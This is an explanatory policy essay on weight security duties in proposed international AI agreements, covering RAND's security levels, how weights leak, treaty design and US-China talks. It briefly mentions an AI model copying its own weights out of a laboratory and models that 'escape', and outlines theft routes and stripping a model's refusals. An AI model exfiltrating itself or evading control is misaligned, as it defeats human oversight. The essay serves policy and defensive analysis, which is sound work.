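# Weight security obligations in proposed international AI agreements

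## Frontier weights, how they leak, and what an agreement could require

A weight security obligation is a duty, under an agreement between states, to protect AI model weights from theft, leakage or unauthorised transfer. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that make it work. The duty matters most for frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Several versions are under discussion, but as of October 2026 no binding international agreement appears to contain one, so the treaty terms described below are proposals.

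### The file and its copies

A modern AI model passes information through layers of connected units, and training adjusts the strength of each connection until the model makes fewer mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that a weight is the strength of one such connection. A large model has billions of weights. The file that stores them reaches terabytes in size, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, RAND, 2024). Later work takes its scale of security levels from that study.

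Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, and the main stage of training alone occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Using stolen weights costs far less. According to RAND, a thief who has them needs only two more things. One is the computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated in 2024 would cost under half a cent for roughly 750 words. The other is the architecture, the layout of the network, which the thief may be able to work out from the weights.

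A large training run needs a great many chips with fast links between them, because all the chips must keep exchanging corrections to the weights. Answering a question takes only enough chips to hold one copy of the weights and pass the text through. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to the outside. Such a group could serve text to users but could not usefully join a large training run spread over many sites.

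Model weights can be copied without removing the original, and the copy works just as well. This makes them harder to inspect than the materials covered by older arms control agreements. Inspectors can weigh a stock of plutonium to find out whether any is missing, but they can't determine whether a copy of the weights exists elsewhere by checking that the original file is in place. The owner may not know either because, as RAND notes, most intrusions by the more advanced attackers go on for years before anyone discovers them.

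The owner also cannot recall a leaked copy. Hosting sites can take a file down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual users, but anyone who kept the file can post it again. The developer also can no longer monitor how people use the model. CBS News describes a recent example of such monitoring in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Anthropic was able to ban and report accounts that had used its Claude models in ways that might support biological weapons work, in part because those models run on systems the company oversees. It could not have banned a thief running Claude on his own chips, because he would not have needed an account. As *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes, a thief could also remove the model's trained refusals and distribute the altered version at scale.

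### Four ways to lose control

A leak is any unintended loss of control over weights. It can begin with an outsider, an insider or a mistake.

Theft by outsiders is the most familiar way for weights to leak. RAND catalogued 38 ways attackers could get at weights, from exploiting outdated software to armed break-ins, and found that attackers had already used the vast majority of them against real targets of some kind. Some are within reach of almost anyone. For example, a $180 USB cable can give its owner full remote control of a device.

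In insider theft, the thief already has access to the weights file or to the systems around it. The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that this is a significant source of risk. Insider theft overlaps with outside theft, because intelligence services bribe or extort employees, or place their own candidates in jobs. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the highest level of protection, adds another kind of insider, an AI model that copies its own weights out of the laboratory.

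Someone can expose weights by accident by misconfiguring a server or leaving an extra copy on a less secure machine. Anyone who finds that copy can then access the weights, however well the other copies are protected.

In a release, unlike a leak, the developer publishes the weights deliberately. Anyone may download the resulting open-weight model, so a release makes the weights as widely available as the worst leak would. RAND sees no value in guarding particular copies of a model once it is public. The distinction matters in a treaty because, if the parties forbid leaks but permit release, a developer may publish weights that its government was bound to protect the day before. Whether states should restrict release is a separate and bitterly disputed question.

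Using "leak" and "theft" loosely also makes the record look contradictory. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. These findings can both be true if "leak" covers more than theft, as it does here.

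Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model so that the student picks up some of the teacher's ability. It doesn't require the teacher's weights, so even if a company kept its weights secure, others could still copy some of its model's ability from the answers it sells to customers. Blocking suspicious accounts is only a partial defense because, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), foreign actors have also bought logs of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts.

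RAND lists distillation among its 38 methods, so a treaty that adopted RAND's list unchanged would cover it. That would be a mistake, or at least should be a deliberate choice. Distillation is countered by limiting queries and checking customers, rather than with locks and isolated networks. Including it in the definition of a "leak" would also bring an open dispute between the United States and China into the treaty. China has rejected the American allegations of distillation and promised "countermeasures" if the United States uses them as a pretext for containing Chinese developers.

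Research know-how also falls outside the definition, so a duty confined to weights does not protect it. According to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), someone who steals a weight file has a working model at once, while someone who steals a training method still needs chips, data and engineers to use it, but can apply it to one model after another. Know-how is also harder to guard, because people carry it in their memory and share it in conversation.

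### Security levels and attacker classes

Most attempts to specify how well a state must guard the weights file use RAND's scale of security levels, which runs from SL1 to SL5. Each level corresponds to a class of attacker, which RAND calls an operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) and describes by the people, time and money behind a single operation. The figures below are rough upper bounds for each class. The last column gives one of the many measures RAND lists.

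| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Size of the operation | One measure at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | One person, several days, $1,000 | Require a second proof of identity at login |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists (OC2) | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Keep weights only on servers, never on staff computers |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or one insider with far fewer means but real access | Let staff reach the weights only through software that hinders copying |
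| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers (OC4) | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Cap the rate of outgoing data in hardware |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Store weights on a completely isolated network |

The levels are cumulative. For redundancy, RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

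The SL4 measure shows how the size of the file can help the defender. Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes and the hardware limits output to one megabyte per second. A thief would need about 23 days to extract the file, even by using the whole channel and blocking all ordinary traffic. Customers might hardly notice the cap, because one megabyte per second is a great deal of text. RAND's experts disagreed about the measure. Some thought it an extremely useful tool that would do little harm to legitimate use, while others thought it would be ineffective and would severely harm that use.

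The experts disagreed more towards the top of the scale. Some believed that the SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker, while others believed that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND writes that a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, or most of them, but that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Thiergart and colleagues wrote a draft standard for a group that hopes to give laboratories the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

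An international agreement aimed only at well-resourced terrorist organisations could in principle stop at SL3, because those organisations belong to OC3. But if the United States and China promised each other SL5, each would be among the attackers the other was guarding against. Such a treaty would require each party to build defences that the other's intelligence services cannot beat and, if compliance is to be verified, to let the other party gain some confidence that it has done so.

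### What the duty could say

Even after an agreement sets a security level, a state's promise can concern a result, a standard of conduct, a facility, a report, or the mere possession of certain weights. That choice determines who is at fault when something goes wrong.

In a hypothetical case, a company in the invented country of Norland keeps the weights of a frontier model in its own data centre. Norland's law requires SL3, and in March government inspectors find that the company complies. In June a criminal gang bribes an engineer, who bypasses the copying controls and carries the weights out on a set of drives. The company discovers the loss in August and tells the government the same day. The government is embarrassed and waits five weeks before telling its treaty partners.

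If Norland promised that no weights would leak, it broke that promise in June, and the March inspection is no defence. A rule about results is easy to apply once the leak is public, but it gives Norland a strong reason to hide the leak. It also demands something no government can guarantee, given how little RAND is willing to claim even for SL5.

Under a standard of conduct, the leak does not by itself prove a breach. International lawyers call the general form of this duty due diligence. A state must take reasonable measures to prevent harm, and others judge it by those measures, not by the outcome. Norland legislated and inspected, so it probably complied. The treaty might be more exact and require a particular security level. If it requires SL3, Norland could still argue that it complied, but with more difficulty, because RAND designed SL3 to stop attackers such as a bribed insider. If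 it requires SL4, Norland was already in breach in March, and would have been even if the engineer had stayed honest. The parties could still argue about what "SL4" means, because RAND defines each level by the attacker it stops and offers the measures as a rough benchmark, "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". Negotiators would have to write the testable rules themselves.

A required-facility rule specifies where weights must be kept rather than how they must be protected. The parties might agree that weights above some threshold may exist only in designated buildings, perhaps modelled on the "weight enclave" in the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, which is a single physical site within a network that has no outside connection, with a physical cap on the data that can leave. Norland would have broken this rule by leaving the file in the company's own data centre. If the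 same engineer had stolen the file from a designated building, Norland would have complied, and responsibility would fall on whoever ran the building, possibly all the parties jointly. Scher and Thiergart point out that confinement also helps with monitoring, because if security can keep weights from leaving a data centre, monitors who watch that data centre can track every copy of the model in use.

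Under a reporting duty with, say, a 72-hour deadline, the theft itself is not a violation, but Norland's five weeks of silence is. Such a duty imposes little burden and gives other states time to prepare, though it doesn't help with leaks that the company never notices.

A ban on holding certain weights applies from the earliest point. If Norland's model had capabilities the treaty prohibits, Norland was in breach from the day training finished, long before the gang found its engineer. The theft only added a second unlawful holder for somebody to track down. If the model lacked those capabilities, the ban doesn't cover the case.

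Negotiators can combine these forms, though some combinations work poorly. If a state promises that no leaks will occur and also agrees to report any leak within three days, it must report its own violation. The reporting duty is much easier to honour alongside a standard of conduct, because a state that took proper care can admit a leak without admitting a breach of the agreement.

The proposals differ in which of these forms they use and whom they bind. The most modest would have rival states cooperate only to keep weights from terrorists and other non-state actors. More demanding ones would set shared security standards for a coalition or a treaty, move frontier weights into joint international facilities, or halt training and then decide what to do with existing models. A legal approach would hold states responsible for preventing leaks from private companies on their territory. Opponents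 reject binding obligations altogether. Much of the disagreement is about how likely frontier weights are to leak and whether a leak would defeat limits on computing power or on what models may do, both of which are hard to establish. The rest is about whether one state can check another's security without learning how to defeat it, and about who should pay.

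## Keeping weights from terrorists as common ground for rival states

Rival states could sign a pact to keep model weights from terrorists while agreeing on very little else. A state that steals a rival's weights gains at the rival's expense, but if a terrorist group obtains them, neither state gains and both become possible targets.

### Why both rivals would lose

A government can deter another government by threatening its cities, its armies and the survival of its regime, but it has much less to threaten when the enemy is a small group in hiding. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) conclude that great powers can restrain one another's intentions but have to restrict what terrorists are able to do.

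Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had limited expertise but killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000 when it released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. They argue that AI could give a similar group step-by-step guidance on designing and spreading a lethal pathogen. A contagious disease would cross borders, so an outbreak that began with a model stolen in California could kill people in Shanghai. The argument that both governments are at risk depends on how much the model would add to what the group could do without it.

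Guarding only its own weights may not be enough to protect either country. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Chan discusses safeguards on AI products and writes that malicious users will look for the least restrictive system in either country, which he calls "safety arbitrage". Thieves can likewise look for the least secure laboratory. If every American laboratory reached SL4 while one Chinese laboratory with an equally capable model stayed at SL2, a criminal gang would target the Chinese laboratory, and further American spending would do little to stop it. Each country's safety would depend partly on the other's security, which separate national policies can't address.

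Chan also worries that a non-state group might attack one power and disguise the attack as the work of the other. Two governments that had never discussed such a case would have to work out during the crisis who was responsible.

### The nonproliferation plan in *Superintelligence Strategy*

Hendrycks and colleagues divide the work of keeping dangerous AI from terrorists into compute security, information security and AI security.

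Compute security means knowing where advanced AI chips are and keeping them from smugglers. Sellers would need licences that identify the chips, the recipient and any intended transfer. Officers would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, and obsolete chips would go through verified disposal. A chip can also estimate its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by measuring signal delays from several known points. That is usually precise enough to identify the country it is in, so it could be switched off if it is not allowed there.

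Information security covers the weights and the research ideas behind them. Companies would restrict access to the weights to staff who need it and would watch for insider threats, including employees who might publish a model because they believe everyone should have it. Governments would help companies vet applicants and would tell them what they know about attackers' methods.

AI security deals with people who reach the model through the company's own service. Its tools include trained refusals, filters on questions and answers, and identity checks on customers. These tools don't stop someone who already has the weights, so AI security depends on information security to protect them.

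The paper compares keeping AI chips and weights from terrorists to the way nuclear powers guard fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in bombs. The comparison works fairly well for chips, which are scarce physical objects from a few factories, but badly for weights, because a thief can copy them without removing the originals. Hendrycks and colleagues seem to accept this, since they compare information to a bioweapons "cookbook", which nobody can withdraw once it is public.

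Zheng Lefeng, a Chinese contributor to the same collection as Chan, also has doubts about the wider nuclear analogy. The Nonproliferation Treaty mainly governed the behaviour of states. It constrained terrorists indirectly, through controls on materials, duties on governments to regulate the firms and people under their jurisdiction, and a consensus that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable. Zheng argues that this system can't simply carry over to AI, which is cheap to acquire, commercial and already widespread. This is a good argument against relying on material controls, but a weaker one against requiring governments to regulate their own firms. That duty is the closest of the three to a weight security obligation, and it doesn't depend on counting a stockpile.

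Hendrycks and colleagues say less about what states should promise each other. Their concrete suggestion for an international agreement on weights is a ban on releasing models that match expert virologists. This would not prevent leaks, because a state could obey the ban while one of its companies kept the same weights on a badly protected server. An agreement to keep weights from terrorists would also need a rule on server security, which they leave to companies and national governments.

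### Secure against terrorists, open to rivals

The same paper's theory of deterrence seems to require weak security. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that any great power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let that rival alone reach superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Because each side knows this, each would hold back. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

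*Superintelligence Strategy* describes hostile steps that escalate from spying on developers' messages and devices, to stealing weights and covertly damaging training runs, to open cyberattacks on data centres, and finally to physical attacks. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) works only if rivals can see what a laboratory is doing and can stop it, so a laboratory that nobody could penetrate would undermine MAIM.

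To deal with the conflict, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend security that stops well-resourced terrorist organisations and ideological insiders, but advise against trying to keep out the most capable states. Trying would take years and alarm the rival. American companies would also lose many of their researchers, since Hendrycks and colleagues say that a double-digit percentage at most of these companies are Chinese nationals. Their recommendation corresponds to roughly SL3 on RAND's scale, with a deliberate decision not to pursue SL5.

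Such a position is possible in theory, since RAND puts the budget of the largest state operations at about a thousand times that of a crime syndicate. But controls that stop an engineer paid by a gang also stop one paid by an intelligence service. The gap between the two kinds of attacker may also close. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves expect AI to give small groups hacking abilities that only states and highly skilled operatives have now. If they are right, defences against terrorists will have to rise towards the level that keeps out states.

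The conflict is smaller than it looks, though, because MAIM only requires a rival to know about a dangerous project and be able to disable it, not to copy anything. Strong weight security would leave that kind of deterrence in place, since a data centre would still need electricity and cooling even if no outsider could take its weights. Hendrycks and colleagues also point out that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles.

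Securing weights against theft would take away a rival's quieter options for sabotage, because corrupting a training run unnoticed requires access to many of the same systems that a thief needs. A worried rival would then have to choose between doing nothing and attacking openly, perhaps by striking a power station in peacetime. This seems to me the real drawback of combining the two halves of the paper, and inspection is the paper's main answer to it.

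Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could examine code on site and report only whether a facility was building a destabilising model. They call the idea speculative. Until something like it exists, better weight security will leave rivals less certain about what is happening inside each other's facilities.

A state may also hold weights it has stolen from a rival. Suppose Norland's intelligence service copies a frontier model from a foreign company and keeps it on a poorly protected server. A criminal gang could then steal the model from Norland, however well the company protected its own copy. An agreement to keep weights from terrorists should therefore cover every frontier model a state holds, including stolen ones. Norland would never declare the stolen model, so its compliance for that model would depend on its own wish to keep it from the gang.

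### The talks of 2026

The United States and China held their first intergovernmental dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. It produced nothing substantial, which Zheng attributes to different views of the threat, different policies and political change in Washington. In early 2026, Chan, Zheng and two others published their essays, which grew out of an unofficial dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019.

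The essays show how much the two sides can agree on. Chan recommends common limits on dangerous outputs, sharing information about malicious users, and an emergency line. Qi Haotian, another Chinese contributor, supports cooperation in small steps on specific dangers, provided it doesn't hold back poorer countries' development. Zheng thinks the subject is easier than most because neither power has to restrain its own AI programme, but wants any bilateral understanding to grow into a multilateral one. Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings is more doubtful, noting that computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive sites that made older arms control easier.

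None of the four proposes a duty to guard weights. One reason may be that, as Chan observes in describing the danger, anyone can use frontier models for a few hundred dollars. A terrorist who can get what he needs as a customer has no reason to steal the weights. Weight security matters most when he can't get it through the company's service, either because the model is not on sale or because its safeguards work.

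During a summit in Beijing in May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China would "set up a protocol" on best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. This could refer to stealing a model's weights or just to opening an account to use it. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, described the aim as keeping bad actors from exploiting the models, which customer checks might achieve without new weight security measures. China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to talks.

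Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. Lim and Kok report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) that the two sides agreed to keep talking and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the countries' trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

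Days later, after Trump and Xi met in Washington, both governments announced a standing dialogue and a communication channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The main difference is that the White House writes "super intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". Neither passage mentions non-state actors or the protocol Bessent had promised in May.

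The value of the channel depends on what counts as an incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the term includes a stolen model, and who sits at each end of the line. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from the Chinese state broadcaster's social media account 玉渊谭天, describes the plans for November. It lists common grades of risk, rules on which incidents to report and how fast, and a larger voice for China and other countries. The incidents it names are models that go out of control or escape. That description would cover a model that copied its own weights out of a laboratory, but it might not cover a person who stole them.

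Including theft would ask more of both governments, because a rival that hears of a stolen model may go looking for the same hole in the defences. (Whether international law already requires such a warning is a separate matter.)

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. Neither report mentions weights.

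The AI dialogue was a separate meeting. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month, and UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave the date as the 27th. Both reports predate the meeting, so they don't show whether it took place or what the delegates discussed. Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent promised an exchange of testing methods and a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither the plans he described nor those in the Chinese account included guarding weights.

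Even if weights reach the agenda, the United States and China may not send the right people to discuss them. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that in both countries, expertise in testing models and the authority to make decisions often belong to different people. In the United States, no single institution is clearly responsible for model evaluation, release decisions, or diplomacy with China on AI risk.

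### What nuclear rivals shared and withheld

Governments have helped rivals guard weapons and dangerous materials before. Hendrycks and colleagues point to the Nunn–Lugar programme, through which the United States helped Russia secure enriched uranium and chemical weapons after the Soviet collapse. Conditions were unusually good for cooperation because Russia was short of money, the danger was obvious, and much of the help was secure storage and dismantling, which did not require either side to hand over warhead designs.

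Cooperation with China went less well. In the 1990s, American and Chinese weapons laboratories discussed how to protect and account for nuclear material. The exchanges collapsed around the end of the decade, when a US congressional committee under Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American warhead designs, which China denied. The accusation made further contact politically impossible, even though the material was no safer than before.

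After 2001 the United States reportedly paid for fences and detection equipment in Pakistan, a partner rather than a rival, but withheld the coded locks that prevent unauthorised people from arming a warhead. Pakistani officials feared that American devices might contain a hidden off switch.

In these cases, help was easier to give with the building around the weapon than with anything close to the weapon itself. Something similar is probably true of AI. RAND has already published its basic measures, so an American official who recommended them to a Chinese counterpart would reveal nothing secret. Sharing the design of a particular laboratory's SL5 network would be riskier, because anyone who understands the network is better placed to defeat it. An agreement against terrorists would mostly need the basic measures, which are easier to share.

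On model testing, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) similarly says that the two countries could discuss how to organise the teams that try to make a model misbehave, but should not share specialist knowledge in fields such as biology or explain how they prompt models to disclose sensitive data. Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state-backed think tank in Beijing, has also said that cooperation need not involve sharing model parameters.

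Chinese suspicion of donated American security software would be harder to remove. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that companies might announce that their weights contain back doors, whether or not they do, to unsettle thieves. A Chinese laboratory that had read this would hesitate to install the software.

### When the rival is the thief each side fears

Both governments may worry more about each other than about terrorists. Lim and Kok describe accusations of AI theft alongside the talks. In November, Bessent called America's lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, the same week the Commerce Department tightened chip restrictions. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former US officials recommend the talks partly because they offer insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. That argument may persuade Congress, but it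 also gives Beijing a reason to send delegates who say little. Semafor found that even American supporters of the talks were wary of trusting China, while sceptics thought the dialogue could backfire.

This is a serious objection to anything that would let one side inspect the other, but a weaker one to a promise by each state to guard its own weights. A state that cheats on an arms limit gains weapons, while one that cheats on weight security saves some money and time. Because lax security also leaves a state's models open to the rival's spies as well as to terrorists, fear of the rival gives each government a reason to keep the promise.

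Private companies are the weaker point because security costs a developer money and slows its work, while most of the harm from a terrorist attack would fall on other people. A developer may therefore spend less on security than its government would want. An agreement could commit each government to a minimum standard for all its frontier developers. Such an agreement would be far short of the "arms control treaty for AI" that Chan, speaking to AFP before the Shenzhen summit, called "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

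Without inspections, the United States would have to take China's word that a laboratory in Hangzhou met the standard, and China would have to trust the United States about a laboratory in San Francisco. Each country's intelligence service might know whether the other's laboratory was secure, because it may have tried to break in. But if it had found an easy way in, its government couldn't complain without giving up that access.

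## Shared security standards for a coalition or a treaty

If governments only promise to guard weights from terrorists, each one decides for itself what counts as guarding them. An agreement could instead set a common security standard that laboratories in every member state must meet. The members might be a few allies or, more ambitiously, the United States and China.

### Why members might want one rule

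Allies have more reason than rivals to worry about a member with weak security, because they share more with each other. A developer may keep copies of its model in data centres in several friendly countries to serve customers there, and stealing any one copy is enough to obtain the model.

Suppose a model's weights are stored at five sites. Four have a 1% chance of leaking them in a given year, the fifth has a 20% chance, and the risks are independent. The chance of at least one leak is about 23%. Halving the risk at all four safer sites lowers it only to about 22%, while halving the risk at the fifth site lowers it to less than 14%. These numbers are invented, but whenever one site is much worse than the others, spending money elsewhere does little to reduce the total risk. The government responsible for the worst site may still be slow to pay for repairs because, like a developer, it would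 bear only part of the harm from a leak.

A common rule also addresses competition between companies. A developer that accepts slower work and higher costs for security falls behind if its competitors don't do the same. Fist, Khan and colleagues say in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that any AI policy should avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious laboratories and countries. A binding minimum meets that criterion more easily than a voluntary pledge, which most disadvantages the developers that keep it.

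Companies could agree on minimum security standards among themselves, but competitors who coordinate risk antitrust liability. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, the leading American laboratories are asking Congress for legal protection to cooperate against theft and distillation. The institute would grant it only to laboratories that regularly release open-weight models after independent risk evaluations. If a government sets the standards, the companies don't need to reach an agreement. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that Washington should treat laboratory security as a national security responsibility, not as a private business decision.

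A shared security standard has two drawbacks. First, members may settle on whatever the least willing member will accept, and a laboratory that would have done more may then stop at that minimum. Second, if the standard prescribes the same design everywhere, a thief who finds one flaw can use it against every laboratory. Negotiators can reduce the second risk by specifying which attackers a laboratory must stop and leaving the design to the laboratory, but they have no equally simple remedy for the first.

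### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) contains the fullest proposal to combine security with other duties. After reviewing earlier proposals, it recommends a treaty that would require close oversight of developers training models above a compute threshold. The treaty would cover private and public developers and civilian and military models, and would need both the United States and China as members.

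The threshold is the amount of computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Scholefield and colleagues leave AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, to set and revise the number and perhaps to add other measures. The proposals they reviewed range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference that would determine which developers have security obligations. One Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed performs 10^21 operations in about a month, so the lowest threshold would cover a student who rents a single chip. Reaching 10^25 in a month takes about 10,000 such chips. A demanding security standard makes sense only near the top of that range.

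Developers above the threshold would face three kinds of audit:

- **Models.** Safety institutes or other public bodies would test the model during its development, with some access to its inner workings.
- **Security.** Auditors would examine how the developer protects its information. Scholefield and colleagues justify this by the danger that attackers who obtain weights, source code or training data could strip out safety filters.
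- **Governance.** Auditors would examine how the developer manages risk and whether it has a "safety culture", a term from the nuclear industry for an organisation whose staff put safety first.

Accredited private firms could carry out the security and governance audits. Scholefield and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that such audits are less likely than model tests to need sensitive information. This seems doubtful for weight security, because an auditor's record of where a laboratory's defences are weak would be valuable to a thief. The audit firm would then need strong defences of its own.

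Under the paper's detailed provisions, safety institutes decide whether a model poses an unacceptable risk, and member states must then make sure its development stops. An institute could not close a laboratory whose government refused to act, even though, according to the abstract, the network of institutes has authority to pause development.

That pause follows from the model audit, and the provisions name no consequence for failing the security audit. Suppose Norland's company passes every model test but keeps its weights on a badly protected server. An institute might call for a pause because theft would lead to malicious use, which is one of the risks it must consider. The company would dispute this reading. A treaty could avoid the argument by making adequate security a condition of further training. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, suggests a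 domestic version in which Congress would require companies to secure their weights against theft before they train more powerful models.

Members would also have to accept one another's findings, because a safety institute may get deep access only to models developed in its own country. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote, China had no official national institute, though researchers had identified five Chinese bodies that together did similar work. The United States would therefore have to decide which Chinese body's certificates to trust.

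Scholefield and colleagues favour using shared benefits and trade incentives to attract members. Under one scheme they review, an international body would certify states that meet its standards, and certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. This would give a government a commercial reason to deal with a poorly secured laboratory when the risk of a leak alone might not persuade it to act.

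### What rivals could standardise without exposing their defences

Unlike allies, the United States and China cannot show each other much of their security. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025) examined four dangers of working with a rival: the work might advance dangerous capabilities in general, help the rival in particular, expose secrets, or give the rival a chance to do damage. They judged shared protocols relatively safe on all four counts, because a protocol mostly records what both sides already know.

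Bucknall and colleagues would keep each laboratory's own measures for securing weights confidential, but they suggest three areas for cooperation. Researchers could jointly develop cryptographic methods suited to very large weight files. They could work out how an outsider might confirm that security is adequate without access to the weights. They could also agree on how AI systems should connect to hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that store encryption keys.

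Shared security standards have a precedent in cryptography. Countries have agreed on security standards through the International Organization for Standardization while building their own secure systems. This works because a good encryption method stays safe even when everyone knows it, as long as the key is secret. A thief who copies an encrypted two-terabyte file can't read it without the key, which is short enough to write on a slip of paper.

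The precedent covers only part of the problem. A model's owner has to decrypt the weights to run it, even if only inside the chip. Protection then also depends on who can enter the building, who can change the software and whether anyone reads the logs. A laboratory that published its guard rota and alarm settings would be less safe. Rivals can therefore most easily standardise the parts of weight security that already resemble cryptography.

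Bucknall and colleagues also mention that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for coded locks on nuclear weapons. Both sides gained from preventing an unauthorised detonation, and the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing anything about the warheads. The United States later withheld the same kind of lock from Pakistan.

Rivals could still abuse the process. States and companies have used standard-setting to favour their own products, and a state that helps build a tool for checking compliance might hide a back door in it to fake its own results. To counter this, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying outsiders who find flaws.

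### What existing texts require

The closest existing texts to a shared security standard are two voluntary codes, a regional law with a code attached, and a US export rule that the government soon abandoned.

The G7 governments published the Hiroshima Process code of conduct in 2023. It advises developers of advanced AI to keep weights in a secure environment with limited access, guard against insider threats and review their security measures regularly. The code is voluntary and does not specify which class of attacker those measures should withstand. Participating developers report on their own practices through a system run by the OECD.

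In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised to invest in protecting unreleased weights from hackers and insiders. The signatories included the Chinese developer Zhipu and the leading American laboratories. Bucknall and colleagues point out that only companies signed, so the text places no obligations on governments. They see a role for governments in setting the criteria for judging company safety frameworks and making sure companies keep their promises.

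The European Union's AI Act, which is in force, requires adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" and for the physical infrastructure behind them. It presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP pose this risk. It does not cover models used only for military purposes. The code of practice of July 2025 gives companies one way to comply. A company that signs must state which attackers it intends to stop, including insiders and non-state groups outside the company, and adopt measures that meet this goal.

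The code comes closer than the other texts to the attacker-based approach of RAND's security levels, and it also connects security with reporting. The AI Act defines serious incidents in terms of AI systems rather than the models inside them, which left it unclear whether a company had to report a break-in. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that the European Commission, the sole enforcer of the rules on models, resolved this with guidelines that count serious cybersecurity breaches as incidents, which would presumably include the theft of weights.

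In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule on the "diffusion" of AI. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with easier terms for a group of close allies. It also set security conditions for data centre operators seeking standing approval to obtain large numbers of advanced American chips. Washington could have imposed security standards on foreign data centres without a treaty because they needed the chips. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it.

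| Text | What it requires on weights | Whom it binds | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima code (2023) | Secure storage, limited access, safeguards against insiders | Nobody in law | Developers report on themselves |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Investment in protecting unreleased weights | Nobody in law; companies made the promises | Companies publish their own safety frameworks |
| EU code of practice (2025) | A stated class of attackers to stop, and measures to match | Companies that sign; the AI Act also binds those that don't | European Commission |
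| US diffusion rule (2025, abandoned) | Export licences for weights; security conditions for some data centres | Exporters and operators that needed American chips | US Commerce Department |

The European code and the American rule both exempted models weaker than the best open-weight model. Guarding a file does little good when anyone can download something better. But a treaty with the same exemption would let a non-member weaken every member's duties. If a Chinese company outside the agreement published the weights of a model as good as Norland's, Norland's company could immediately stop protecting its own weights.

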